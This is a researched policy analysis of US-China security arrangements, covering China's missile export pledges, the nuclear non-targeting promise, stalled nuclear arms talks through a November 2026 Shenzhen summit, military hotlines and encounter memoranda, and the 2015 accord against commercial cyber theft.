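| 1991–92 | An end to the June 1991 sanctions | A private letter and a public statement that it would follow the MTCR guidelines | Whether the guidelines covered the M-11 |
| 1994 | An end to the August 1993 sanctions | A signed promise not to export missiles above the MTCR threshold | Components, the annex and verification |
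| 2000 | A waiver for past transfers and new satellite licences | A statement against any help with nuclear-capable missiles, and a promise of export rules | When the rules would appear and how China would enforce them |

The 2000 arrangement broke down within a year. Kan cites a Washington Times report that a Chinese company delivered 12 shipments of missile components to Pakistan in the first months of 2001. On 1 September, the George W. Bush administration sanctioned the China Metallurgical Equipment Corporation and again refused to let American satellites go to China. China published its export rules and control list on 25 August 2002, 21 months after promising them "at an early date" and two months before Jiang was due to meet Bush. The list closely followed the MTCR's. China applied to join the MTCR in 2004, but the members had not admitted it by 2015.

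### What the pledges changed

The best evidence that the pledges had some effect is Diamond's report that, by 1998, American officials acknowledged that China had stopped selling complete ground-to-ground missiles and their major subsystems, although it still sold components and technology, notably to Pakistan and Iran. The Clinton administration did conclude in 2000 that complete M-11s had reached Pakistan. Kan remarks that this decision took eight years, so the missiles were probably those that analysts had reported seeing in 1992.

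Chinese companies therefore seem to have kept the part of the promise that both governments had defined most precisely. Sanctions and the wish for American satellites probably contributed, and a change in what customers needed may have too. Once Pakistan could build missiles with Chinese parts and advice, it had less reason to buy finished ones. The CIA told Congress in 2004 that Chinese companies were helping Pakistan move towards serial production of solid-fuel missiles. An intelligence report covering 2011 still listed Chinese suppliers and described them as "primarily private". Kan cautions that some could belong to the state or have official support.

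The export rules of 2002 improved on earlier pledges by making it illegal under Chinese law for a company to sell parts without a licence. Those pledges had bound only the government, and American officials could never be sure how much it knew about a particular sale. But the rules depend on Chinese officials being willing to enforce them, and the US government repeatedly found reasons to doubt that they were. Between 2009 and 2014 the Obama administration sanctioned companies and individuals in China 18 times for weapons proliferation.

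American policy also did little to deter violations. The United States waived the penalties for earlier sales in return for a pledge, before anyone could see whether China would keep it. When new evidence turned up, officials spent months or years assessing it. In 2000, State Department spokesman Richard Boucher defended the delay by citing the high standard of proof for sanctions and the serious consequences of imposing them. A government that punishes on weak evidence will lose the other side's cooperation, but a supplier who expects years of argument followed by a waiver has little reason to turn down an order.

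### The promise not to target each other

On 27 June 1998 Clinton and Jiang announced that their countries would not target "the strategic nuclear weapons under their respective control" at each other. The White House's *Achievements of U.S.-China Summit* (1998) listed this confidence-building measure first among the security results.

American officials had sought the pledge before Jiang's visit to Washington the previous autumn. The attempt failed because China also wanted both countries to promise never to use nuclear weapons first, according to *U.S. Seeks Pact With China on Targeting Missiles* (Erlanger, 1998). China has made that promise unilaterally since its first nuclear test in 1964. The United States refuses to make it, partly because Japan and other Asian partners rely on American nuclear protection, and American officials regard such promises as impossible to verify. By the summer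 of 1998 China had dropped the condition. At the press conference, Jiang only restated China's policy, and Clinton said the American policy had not changed.

Clinton said the pledge would rule out any accidental launch, show mutual trust and send a helpful signal after the Indian and Pakistani tests, according to the transcript that follows the Clinton administration's *Remarks Prior to Discussions With President Jiang Zemin of China in Beijing* (1998). The claim about accidents was too strong, because removing a missile's target does not prevent an accidental launch and at best changes where the missile lands.

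Nobody could verify the pledge, because a target is a set of coordinates in a computer. Satellite images can show silos and launchers, but not the coordinates a crew has loaded. An inspector would need access to some of the most secret software that either country has. Even that check would mean little, because crews can retarget a missile in minutes, experts told Erlanger.

For the same reason, neither president could rely on the pledge in a crisis. A leader most needs to know where the other side's missiles are aimed when war seems close, but the other side then has the strongest motive to retarget them. The United States and Russia already had a similar arrangement, and both admitted that it would barely slow a nuclear exchange. Some specialists preferred storing warheads apart from their missiles, because putting them back on takes much longer than entering target coordinates.

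Barack Obama and Hu Jintao renewed the promise in November 2009. It is one sentence in the Obama administration's *Joint Statement* (2009), a long document that also covers trade, climate and student exchanges. The pledge counts as durable because it outlasted the Cox Report and the 2001 collision of an American surveillance aircraft with a Chinese fighter. But outsiders cannot know whether either country observed it on any day in the 11 years before the renewal. It lasted partly because it was so easy to keep and breaking it would leave no trace. The later pledge on human control over nuclear use is open to a similar doubt.

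### Why China avoids nuclear talks

Trump has pushed since his first term for a treaty limiting American, Russian and Chinese nuclear weapons. Chinese officials have consistently refused, saying their arsenal is much smaller. Qian made the same comparison in Washington in 1994. According to Kuramitsu (2023), in *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks*, the United States had roughly 3,800 warheads and Russia 4,500 in late 2023. The Pentagon expected China to have more than 1,000 by 2030.

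The Chinese argument has some merit. A common ceiling near China's level would require enormous cuts from the other two countries, which neither has offered. A treaty that froze the existing ratios would keep China's arsenal permanently smaller than theirs, and one with a high common ceiling would encourage China to build more. But the argument gets weaker as China's arsenal grows, a tension that APLN's *China-US Nuclear Arms Control Talks* also brings out. The difference in size also does not explain why China should avoid talks about warning times, accidents or misread signals, which need not involve the number of weapons.

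The Biden administration tried that narrower approach. On 6 November 2023 Mallory Stewart, the assistant secretary of state for arms control, met Sun Xiaobo, the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, in Washington for the first such consultation in almost five years. Both governments called the talks candid, in-depth and constructive, but their readouts show different priorities. The Americans stressed openness about China's nuclear forces and practical steps to reduce risks, including in space. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Hold Consultations on Arms Control and Non-proliferation* (2023) lists more subjects, starting with the Non-Proliferation Treaty and cooperation among the five recognized nuclear powers. It does not mention Chinese transparency, but it calls on each side to respect the other's "sovereignty, security and development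 interests", which Beijing takes to include Taiwan.

The officials set no date for another meeting. One senior American told Reuters the next day that the Chinese had revealed nothing new about their buildup or possible changes in doctrine. Nine days after the consultation, Biden and Xi met in California, and the White House reported that they had agreed to continue working-level consultations on arms control.

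The second round never took place. On 17 July 2024 Lin Jian, a foreign ministry spokesman, announced that China had decided to "hold off discussion" of it because of continued American arms sales to Taiwan. The ministry said the sales had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" (DW, *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales*, 2024). Lin said China would keep communicating about arms control if the United States respected China's core interests. The State Department replied that tying arms control to the arms sales undermined strategic stability and raised the risk of an arms race.

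*China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang 2024) lists four arms packages for Taiwan that Washington had approved since the November meeting. They were worth just over $1 billion in all and ranged from military electronics and F-16 spare parts to armed drones. Congress had also appropriated $2 billion in April 2024 to help Taiwan pay for weapons.

Taiwan was probably not the whole explanation. Lin was responding to press reports in which American officials had already disclosed that China was declining a second meeting (Wang 2024, *Arms control consultations with US halted*). In April, before the two larger drone and spare-parts packages, Stewart's bureau was already trying to "jump-start" consultations with China, according to the Arms Control Association's *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control* (2024). Chinese officials had gained little from a meeting at which the Americans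 mainly wanted to hear about Chinese weapons. They gave up almost nothing by suspending the talks, and the suspension let them protest over Taiwan.

This kind of linkage is easiest for the government that wants the talks less. China also used it in 1993, when it refused to discuss missile sales unless Washington cancelled the F-16 sale, and it did not get its way then either. China does not apply linkage to every issue at once. Four months after the suspension, Xi and Biden still agreed in Lima that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

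New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. The United States and Russia had signed it in 2010, and it allowed each of them 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. China was never a party, but the expiry lets its officials object that the countries asking them to accept limits have none of their own. American officials can cite China's growing arsenal as a reason not to return to a limit designed for two countries.

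### The three-way declaration of November 2026

Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the first three-way meeting of their countries' leaders. Trump's stated goal was denuclearization. The leaders issued a short joint text, printed in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The first three of its four points concern reform of the United Nations, refined petroleum supplies and the immunity of state officials from bodies such as the International Criminal Court.

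The fourth consists of two sentences about nuclear weapons. In one, the leaders "reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev used those words in 1985, and the five recognized nuclear powers, including China, repeated them in January 2022. Russian leaders made nuclear threats over Ukraine within weeks of the 2022 statement, so endorsing those words has not reliably restrained leaders.

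The other sentence commits the three countries to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. It sets no date and does not specify who will take part. China can accept it without giving up its earlier position, because discussing risks does not require negotiating numbers. Still, after turning down a second bilateral round in 2024, Beijing has now promised nuclear talks with both of the larger powers.

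Most outside assessments were unenthusiastic. Lotz (2026), in *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal*, noted that the summit produced no reductions or timetable. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association welcomed the sentence on nuclear war but told Reuters, "We need much more than rhetoric." Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London research institute, thought that Putin had gained credibility and Trump a photograph he did not need. Trump rated the summit 12 on a scale of zero to 10. Putin conceded that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

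China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said afterwards that the three governments would stay in touch at working level, which is where the 2023 consultation stalled. At the summit Xi had called for crisis communication mechanisms and the eventual destruction of all nuclear weapons. Xiong (2026), in *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump*, also records Xi's warning that the three powers should not "challenge the red lines of one another". Taiwan is the first of China's red lines, so another large American arms sale to Taiwan could give Beijing a reason to delay the start of the new dialogue.

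## Military hotlines and rules for encounters at sea and in the air

American and Chinese ships and aircraft regularly meet in the seas near China, and a collision there could draw both governments into an unplanned confrontation. Since 1998 their militaries have set up telephone links, annual safety meetings and rules for encounters. None of these limits what weapons either side may own or where it may send them. The meetings have resumed after each interruption so far. The telephone links have been less reliable because Chinese leaders have usually left American calls unanswered during the kind of crisis Washington wanted the links for.

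### A telephone line and a calendar of meetings

In 1996 China fired missiles into waters near Taiwan, and the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area. The two countries then discussed a direct line between their presidents. In April 1998 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright and Foreign Minister Tang Jiaxuan announced a secure link, according to *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026). Clinton said at a press conference with Jiang that the link would make it "easier to confer at a moment's notice" (Pacific Forum, 2022). American officials probably had in mind the hotline that Washington and Moscow had set up after the Cuban missile crisis and used dozens of times.

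The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement dates from January of the same year. Its text, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety* (1998), provides for an annual meeting of two or three days, which the two countries host in turn. An admiral or general leads each delegation, and both sides must approve the agenda. Working groups of specialists study subjects such as how ships should communicate when they meet, and report to the annual meeting. The two sides can also call special meetings about specific concerns. The discussions stay confidential, but the heads of delegation sign a summary that either side may release.

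The agreement uses the language of a binding text, such as "shall" and "enter into force", but it mainly requires the two militaries to talk. It contains no rules on how close a ship may come or who must give way. It remains in force until either side ends it with three months' notice, so it doesn't need the kind of renewal that nearly ended the science agreement in 2024.

The defence ministries had no direct line of their own until 2008. Patterson's *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries* describes years of talks that sped up only after President George W. Bush raised the subject with Hu Jintao in September 2007. The Pentagon announced the Defense Telephone Link in February 2008. In the months between, China refused to let American warships into Hong Kong ahead of a storm.

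### The memoranda of 2014 and their annexes

In August 2014 a Chinese fighter intercepted an American P-8 patrol aircraft at dangerously close range. *When Eagle Meets Dragon* says the incident pushed Washington into eight weeks of negotiation, during which two working groups of officers held five meetings, each a week long. In November 2014 Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel and his Chinese counterpart, Chang Wanquan, signed two memoranda of understanding, one on notifying each other of major military activities and one on safe encounters. Xi had suggested such measures to Obama in 2013.

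Under the first memorandum, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding on Notification of Major Military Activities Confidence-Building Measures Mechanism* (2014), each side may brief the other on new defence white papers and strategies and may invite observers to its exercises, with at least eight weeks' notice. Despite the memorandum's title, neither annex obliges a military to announce an exercise or a missile test in advance. All disclosure is voluntary, so each government can limit its disclosures to what it would have been willing to share anyway. The memorandum lasts indefinitely, and either side can withdraw in writing.

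A third annex, added in 2015, sets out how to use the telephone link in a crisis. According to the text published by the USC US-China Institute, the side that wants a call normally gives 48 hours' written notice, naming the caller, the recipient and the reason. The other side should accept or decline in writing within 24 hours. In a crisis the caller can skip the notice, and if the right officer is unavailable, either side can propose another. Both sides should try to complete an agreed call within 48 hours of the first request.

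A defence ministry could follow this procedure exactly and still take a day to reply with a refusal, which is a very long delay when two crews have just collided.

The second memorandum, *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2014), covers the encounters themselves. Its preamble refers to the international rules for preventing collisions at sea and to the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which Pacific navies had adopted that spring in Qingdao, China. gCaptain's *Pacific Accord on Maritime Code Could Help Prevent Conflicts* describes a draft of the code as a handbook that assigns coloured flares to different situations and lists English phrases. The code, which isn't legally binding either, lets crews who share no language tell each other what they are about to do.

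The two ministries signed an annex on air-to-air encounters a year later, on 15 and 18 September 2015 (U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2015)). China's defence ministry said it covered safe flying, communication between crews, warnings about danger zones and cooperation in emergencies (China Daily's *China, US seal deals on defense* (2015)). The annex gives pilots plenty of room to depart from the rules. The Diplomat's *US China Military Agreements Dodge Deep Differences* (2015) quotes a clause under which pilots follow them "to the extent practicable when compatible with mission requirements". Another clause discourages rude language and gestures in the cockpit.

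Specialists disagreed about the annex's value. Glaser (2015), in *Obama-Xi summit produces landmark deal to reduce dangerous military encounters*, thought that observers had overlooked an important result. CIMSEC's *The US-China Arrangement for Air-to-Air Encounters Weakens International Law* argued that custom and the Chicago Convention on civil aviation already required military pilots to fly with due regard for others, and that the annex reduced this duty to something they "should" do. The annex also encouraged crews to talk by radio but stated that they had no obligation to, and it left each side to follow its own national rules on keeping a safe distance.

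The legal worry seems overstated, since a non-binding memorandum can't cancel a legal duty that comes from another source. The practical worry is harder to answer. When a fighter pilot has orders to drive off a surveillance aircraft, flying close is part of the mission, and a rule that allows exceptions for the mission gives the other crew little protection.

### Calls in a crisis

The first serious test of the presidential line came in May 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. Jiang would not take Clinton's call for several days, and China suspended military contacts.

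On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy EP-3 surveillance aircraft off the southern Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died. The American crew of 24 made an emergency landing on the island, where China held them for 11 days. Neither president used the hotline. According to Freeman and McFarland, the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, waited 12 hours for the foreign ministry to answer a call. Pacific Forum reports that the Chinese answered no calls for 24 hours. John Keefe, who worked at the embassy, called it "the day of phone calls not returned". The maritime agreement was more useful, but only afterwards. That September the two militaries met in Guam under its provision for special meetings to discuss how to avoid another collision.

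The defence link has a similar record. The two militaries use it regularly for routine business, but they apparently did not use it in December 2016, when a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea. The ship's crew acknowledged radio requests to return the drone, then ignored them.

The United States had one clear success with the link, in the autumn of 2020. Chinese leaders feared that Trump might attack China before the US election, and General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, used it to assure his Chinese counterpart that no attack was coming. Freeman and McFarland give part of the credit to unofficial "Track 2" contacts, through which the Pentagon had learned of these fears.

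In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Neither Milley nor Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin could reach a Chinese counterpart. Within days China's foreign ministry cancelled planned talks between regional commanders, the annual defence policy talks and the meetings under the 1998 maritime agreement. It also suspended cooperation on non-military subjects, including climate change and drugs. Although China tied all these subjects to the dispute over Taiwan, it left the agreements themselves in place, including the maritime agreement, which it could have ended with three months' notice.

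Six months later a Chinese high-altitude balloon crossed the United States, and an American fighter shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February 2023. Austin asked for a call over the defence link, and Defence Minister Wei Fenghe refused. The Chinese ministry said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for dialogue. American officials had understood that both sides set up the link for such incidents.

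These cases may make the record look somewhat worse than it is, because American officials complain publicly about refused calls but seldom publicize quiet conversations. Still, the refusals span more than two decades and at least four Chinese defence ministers, so they are hard to attribute to one leader's mood. The telephone links therefore do not count as durable, but the maritime agreement does, because delegations met under it again after the 2001 collision and after the cancellations of 2022.

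### Counting risky intercepts

In October 2023 Ely Ratner, then the Pentagon's senior official for Asia, said that Chinese pilots had made more than 180 risky intercepts of American aircraft since the autumn of 2021, more than in the previous ten years. Including intercepts of allied and partner aircraft, the total was nearly 300. The Pentagon counted encounters in which Chinese pilots manoeuvred recklessly, released flares or chaff (metallic strips that confuse radar), or approached too fast or too close. It published photographs and videos of 15 cases, but no list that would let outsiders check the rest.

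Such a count depends on judgement, and Americans have not always agreed. In September 2015 the crew of a US RC-135 surveillance aircraft described a Chinese intercept as "unsafe". The Pentagon did not use that word, and its spokesman stressed that nothing yet indicated a near collision (The Diplomat's *No More Dangerous Intercepts for US, China Military Aircraft?* (2015)). Part of the increase after 2021 could therefore come from stricter reporting, although some published videos show plainly dangerous flying.

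Chinese officials replied that American surveillance near China's coast was the cause and that Washington should stop it. The exchange reflects a legal dispute. The United States holds that its military may fly and sail anywhere beyond the 12-nautical-mile territorial sea, while China claims a right to restrict foreign military activity in its exclusive economic zone, which extends to 200 nautical miles. The 2014 memorandum did not settle this dispute, and The Diplomat's *The US-China MOU on Air and Maritime Encounters* (2014) predicted within days of the signing that some incidents would continue as a result.

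American commanders reported far fewer risky intercepts after Biden and Xi met in November 2023, although the encounter rules had not changed since 2015. The most likely explanation is that Chinese pilots received different orders once relations improved, which would mean that the rules describe good conduct but do little to bring it about.

### Two views of a hotline

American officials generally see a crisis line as a safety measure. When the two governments announced the memoranda in 2014, Ben Rhodes, a deputy national security adviser, said it was "incredibly important that we avoid inadvertent escalation" (U.S. Pacific Command). General Joseph Dunford, Milley's predecessor, called lowering the chance of miscalculation "the minimum standard" for contacts between the two militaries (U.S. Pacific Command). On this view, a line should work whatever the state of relations, and it matters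 most when they are bad.

Many Chinese strategists see a hotline as a seat belt for a speeding driver. In their view, American commanders who know that a phone call can contain an accident will feel freer to operate near China, and an agreement that makes these operations safer also makes them look legitimate. The argument has some logic, but American surveillance flights off China's coast began before any of these agreements, so the hotlines cannot have caused them and at most make them easier to continue by lowering the risk.

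China also has a tactical reason to stay silent. Freeman and McFarland cite Chinese military writing that describes a crisis as an opportunity to show resolve and gain leverage. A government that answers at once loses some of that leverage by revealing how worried it is. Hu Bo of Peking University adds that the United States and the Soviet Union were militarily balanced, whereas China is the weaker party and can't safely be as open. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University similarly says that, with nuclear weapons, China puts secrecy and the ability to retaliate ahead of reassurance.

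A third explanation is bureaucratic rather than strategic. In the Chinese system, information flows down more easily than up, and an officer who speaks to foreigners without instructions risks being accused of foreign influence. Officers are therefore reluctant to answer the telephone until the top leaders have agreed what to say, which can take days. This fits the silence of 2001 quite well, but not the events of 2023, when the ministry replied with a refusal and gave a political reason for it.

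Another common Chinese view is that military contact is a reward for good relations. Beijing holds that stability comes from American respect for China's "core interests", and it treats crisis procedures as a distraction from that. Washington has at times acted similarly. It suspended military contacts after the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts*.

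The Chinese side had more to gain from answering the 2020 call than the others. Chinese leaders wanted to know whether an attack was coming, and only an American could tell them. In 2016 the Americans were asking for a drone back, and in 2023 they had just shot down a Chinese balloon. One successful call is thin evidence, but it suggests that Chinese leaders answer when they fear something worse than losing face.

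A text hotline that confirms receipt might get around the problem of authority, because a junior officer could show that a message had arrived without having to answer it. Christian Ruhl, a researcher on global risks whom Freeman and McFarland cite, proposes such a line between Washington and Beijing. The first Soviet-American hotline also carried text, so that leaders had time to read and think. Confirming receipt would help when a slow bureaucracy delays a reply, but not when a leader chooses not to reply.

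### Restoring contact after 2023

China kept military contacts to a minimum for more than a year after Pelosi's visit. In June 2023 its new defence minister, Li Shangfu, refused to meet Austin in Singapore. The United States had sanctioned Li in 2018 over purchases of Russian weapons and would not lift the sanctions. Xi removed Li that October, and in November he and Biden agreed to resume high-level military communication, the defence policy talks and the maritime meetings. They also agreed on telephone calls between regional commanders, and Admiral Samuel Paparo and General Wu Yanan held the first one in September 2024.

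Military talks broke down in November 2024 for the first time in a year when China's defence minister, Dong Jun, declined to meet Austin, as Robertson reported in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (2024). China objected to arms sales to Taiwan, the reason it had also given that summer for suspending nuclear talks.

A year later Pete Hegseth, Trump's defence secretary, met Dong in Malaysia and announced that they should set up channels "to deconflict and de-escalate any problems that arise". The details were to come later, according to Indo-Pacific Defense Forum's *U.S., China seek direct military communications to 'deconflict and de-escalate'* (2025). Freeman and McFarland called the announcement a ritual unlikely to have any practical effect, because the two militaries already had so many such channels.

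Trump and Xi took up military crisis communications themselves in September 2026. After Xi's visit to Washington, both governments said they would accelerate work on the issue (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). China's more specific list of results promised that the two militaries would "as soon as possible" finish a memorandum on how to prevent crises and communicate during them, and it also included the separate channel for AI incidents (Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026)).

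The two militaries created a group in 2020 to discuss crisis communications. It met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, where the two sides, represented by Cynthia Carras, a Pentagon director for China policy, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei, discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate (Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026)). The Pentagon calls these talks annual, but a Chinese defence ministry spokesman counted this meeting as only the fourth (Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S.* (2026)), which is a poor rate over six years for a body meant to prepare for emergencies.

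By mid-November the negotiators were trying to finish the memorandum before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the 19th. *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (Церковный, 2026), a Russian magazine article, summarizes a South China Morning Post report that disagreements inside the US administration were slowing them down. If that second-hand account is right, the delay this time came from Washington. In Shenzhen the presidents agreed to map out an "action plan" for a stable relationship (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026).

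In the same week, from 18 to 20 November, officers from both countries held the annual session under the 1998 maritime agreement in Shanghai. They reviewed how the 2014 encounter rules had worked that year and exchanged ideas for 2027 (China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026)). A new memorandum would add little if it only created another hotline. The 2015 annex already sets out how officers should request a call and how soon they should reply, but it doesn't require anyone to accept the call. Any new text without that requirement will depend, like the old ones, on whether Chinese leaders want to talk that day.

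## The 2015 agreement on commercial cyber theft

The encounter rules of 2014 and 2015 let both militaries keep operating much as before. In September 2015 Barack Obama asked Xi for a harder concession, that the Chinese government stop hacking American companies to benefit Chinese ones. Xi promised that his government would not do this, but denied that it ever had. Break-ins by hackers in China had already begun to fall, and specialists disagree about how much the promise contributed to the decline. In 2018 the US government accused China of breaking the promise.

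### An indictment, a breach and a threat of sanctions

In February 2013 Mandiant, an American security company, publicly blamed Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army for years of cyber theft from companies. Obama raised the issue with Xi in California that June. By then Edward Snowden had begun to leak documents about American surveillance, which made it awkward for the United States to criticize other countries for hacking.

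On 19 May 2014 a grand jury in Pennsylvania indicted five officers of Unit 61398 on 31 counts, the first American charges against state employees for hacking. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations* lists as victims five companies in the nuclear, metals and solar industries and a steelworkers' union. One officer allegedly stole Westinghouse's designs for pipes and pipe supports while the company was building four nuclear plants in China. Another allegedly took thousands of files from the solar manufacturer SolarWorld, with details of its costs and its lawyers' advice on a trade case. Prosecutors also alleged that the unit assigned one officer to build a "secret" database on the steel industry for a Chinese state company.

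China's foreign ministry responded within a day. In its statement, *China Reacts Strongly to US Announcement of Indictment Against Chinese Personnel* (2014), spokesman Qin Gang called the charges fabricated and said that neither the government nor the military had ever taken part in cyber theft of trade secrets. He described China as a victim of American intrusions into its ministries, companies and universities, and announced that China was suspending the two governments' working group on cyber issues. A month later, a vice foreign minister, Li Baodong, accused "an individual country" of double standards. The Council on Foreign Relations took this as a rejection of the American distinction between acceptable spying and commercial theft.

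In June 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps the US government's staff records, disclosed a much larger breach. Intruders had reached the data of about 4.2 million current and former employees and, in a separate incident, background-check files on 21.5 million people. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, named China as the leading suspect and added, "You have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did." He thought American spies would have done the same given the chance. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber Intrusion into U.S. Office of Personnel Management* explains that Washington treats spying for national security as a counterintelligence problem and theft for business as a crime. The US government put the personnel breach in the first category, so it added to the anger in Washington but did not change what American negotiators asked for.

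US officials could also now impose sanctions, because in April 2015 Obama had signed an order allowing them against people and companies involved in serious hacking. On 30 August the Washington Post reported that officials were drawing up a list of Chinese companies and individuals who had profited from stolen secrets. Glaser and Vitello (2016), in *Xi's First State Visit to US*, judge that the leak was timed to force a response before Xi arrived in late September. Around the time of the leak, Susan Rice, the national security adviser, apparently warned in Beijing that inaction would spoil the visit.

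Xi sent Meng Jianzhu, the Politburo member in charge of domestic security. From 9 to 12 September, Meng met Rice and the FBI director, along with officials from the State, Treasury and Justice departments and the intelligence agencies, according to The American Presidency Project's *Readout of Senior Administration Officials' Meeting* (2015). The talks ended with an all-night session. An unnamed official then told Reuters that the administration would hold off on sanctions to avoid "casting a shadow over Xi's visit", Fortune (2015) reports. China also arrested a handful of hackers it linked to the personnel breach. It did not publicize the arrests at home, the Council on Foreign Relations notes.

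China had also made its missile pledges of the 1990s in exchange for relief from US sanctions. In 2015 Washington had not yet imposed the sanctions, so it could keep threatening them after the deal.

### What the two presidents ruled out

Under the accord of 25 September 2015, neither government will "conduct or knowingly support" the theft by computer of trade secrets, private business data or other intellectual property if the aim is to give "competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) contain the same sentence making this commitment. The two governments signed no text, but officials had negotiated the wording of these parallel readouts in advance, so neither government could later claim to have promised something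 different.

The ban depends on who acts, how, and above all for whose benefit.

| Case | Does the pledge forbid it? |
|---|---|
| Army hackers copy a turbine design and pass it to a state-owned manufacturer | Yes |
| An intelligence service copies another government's personnel files | No, because no company gains |
| Hackers take a missile design from a private contractor for use by their own armed forces | No, if the purpose is purely military |
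| A criminal gang steals a formula and sells it, without official knowledge | No, but the government should help to investigate |
| An employee carries secret documents out of the building for a foreign rival | No, because the theft did not involve hacking |

Real cases fit these categories less neatly. In August 2014 American prosecutors charged Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, over the theft of data on the C-17 transport plane and the F-22 and F-35 fighters. Data on a military transport could help both an air force and an aircraft manufacturer with civilian customers, so investigators who discover such a theft still have to find out how the data was used.

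Chinese officials could fairly object that the distinction suited the United States. Obama said at the presidents' news conference that the US government did not spy for commercial gain, so the pledge required no change from it. The American surveillance of Chinese companies and universities that Qin had complained about could continue as long as no American firm profited. Some Chinese analysts privately criticized Xi for accepting the distinction, according to Glaser and Vitello. But the distinction also left China's intelligence services free to keep collecting American government secrets.

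Xi admitted no past theft. Before the summit he told the Wall Street Journal that China's government did not steal commercial secrets "in any form", so on China's account the promise only restated existing practice. *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (American Presidency Project, 2015) records Obama saying that Xi could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people. Obama accepted that, and asked only that governments not sponsor theft and that they act when they learn of it. The word "knowingly" in the pledge reflects this limited request, and it gives a government a defence when investigators trace a theft to a contractor instead of an official.

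Obama also kept the sanctions available and said that the question was now, "are words followed by actions?"

Glaser and Vitello describe a further promise not to attack each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime, but neither government's published list includes it. In November 2015 the G20 leaders, meeting in Turkey, endorsed a rule similar to the commercial pledge. Critics thought it weak because it set out only what states "should" do and had no means of enforcement.

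### The ministers' dialogue and the hotline

The presidents also set up a ministerial dialogue, which was to meet by the end of 2015 and then twice a year. The attorney general and the secretary of homeland security led the American side, and Guo Shengkun, the minister of public security, led the Chinese side. The two sides were to review how quickly and how well each government answered the other's requests for help with hacking cases. As part of this procedure, officials could use the hotline to escalate disputes over requests. Chen (2015) reported in *Consensus reached on cybercrime* that it would connect ministers and vice-ministers.

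The first meeting, on 1 December 2015, produced guidelines on what a request should contain and how soon the other side should answer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2015) lists the agencies in the Chinese delegation, including the police, the internet regulator and the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. It does not list the People's Liberation Army, some of whose officers the United States had indicted the year before.

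Xinhua reported after the meeting that an investigation had found that the personnel breach was a criminal case, not a state operation. American officials did not comment. The finding looks doubtful because nobody had seen the stolen records for sale on criminal markets, where thieves would normally try to sell them.

In April 2016 officials held a tabletop exercise, talking through an invented incident. At the June meeting in Beijing they agreed on the hotline's scope and procedures and planned to test it before September, according to "The World and Japan" Database's *Joint Summary of Outcomes* (2016). The ministers welcomed its launch at their third meeting, in December 2016, more than 14 months after the presidents had promised it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016) also describes a joint status report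 on criminal cases and plans to exchange samples of malicious software. By then the two sides were recommending one meeting a year instead of two.

The arrangement survived the change of president. Trump and Xi agreed in April 2017 to a new dialogue on law enforcement and cybersecurity, and it met that October under Attorney General Jeff Sessions and Guo. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue* (2017), the two sides restated the commercial pledge in full, agreed that the documents from the three earlier meetings "remain valid", and promised to keep using the hotline. *Cyberspace Cooperation the New Driver of China-US Relations* (Li, 2017), a commentary by a researcher at a Chinese state think tank, took the meeting as proof that both leaders considered the subject important. The ministers hoped to meet again in 2018 if they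 had made progress, but they do not appear to have met.

### What FireEye counted

American officials soon disagreed about whether China was complying. In November 2015 Bill Evanina, the government's counterintelligence chief, said he had seen "no indication" of any change in Chinese hacking, but anonymous officials told the Washington Post that the Chinese military had cut back its hacking.

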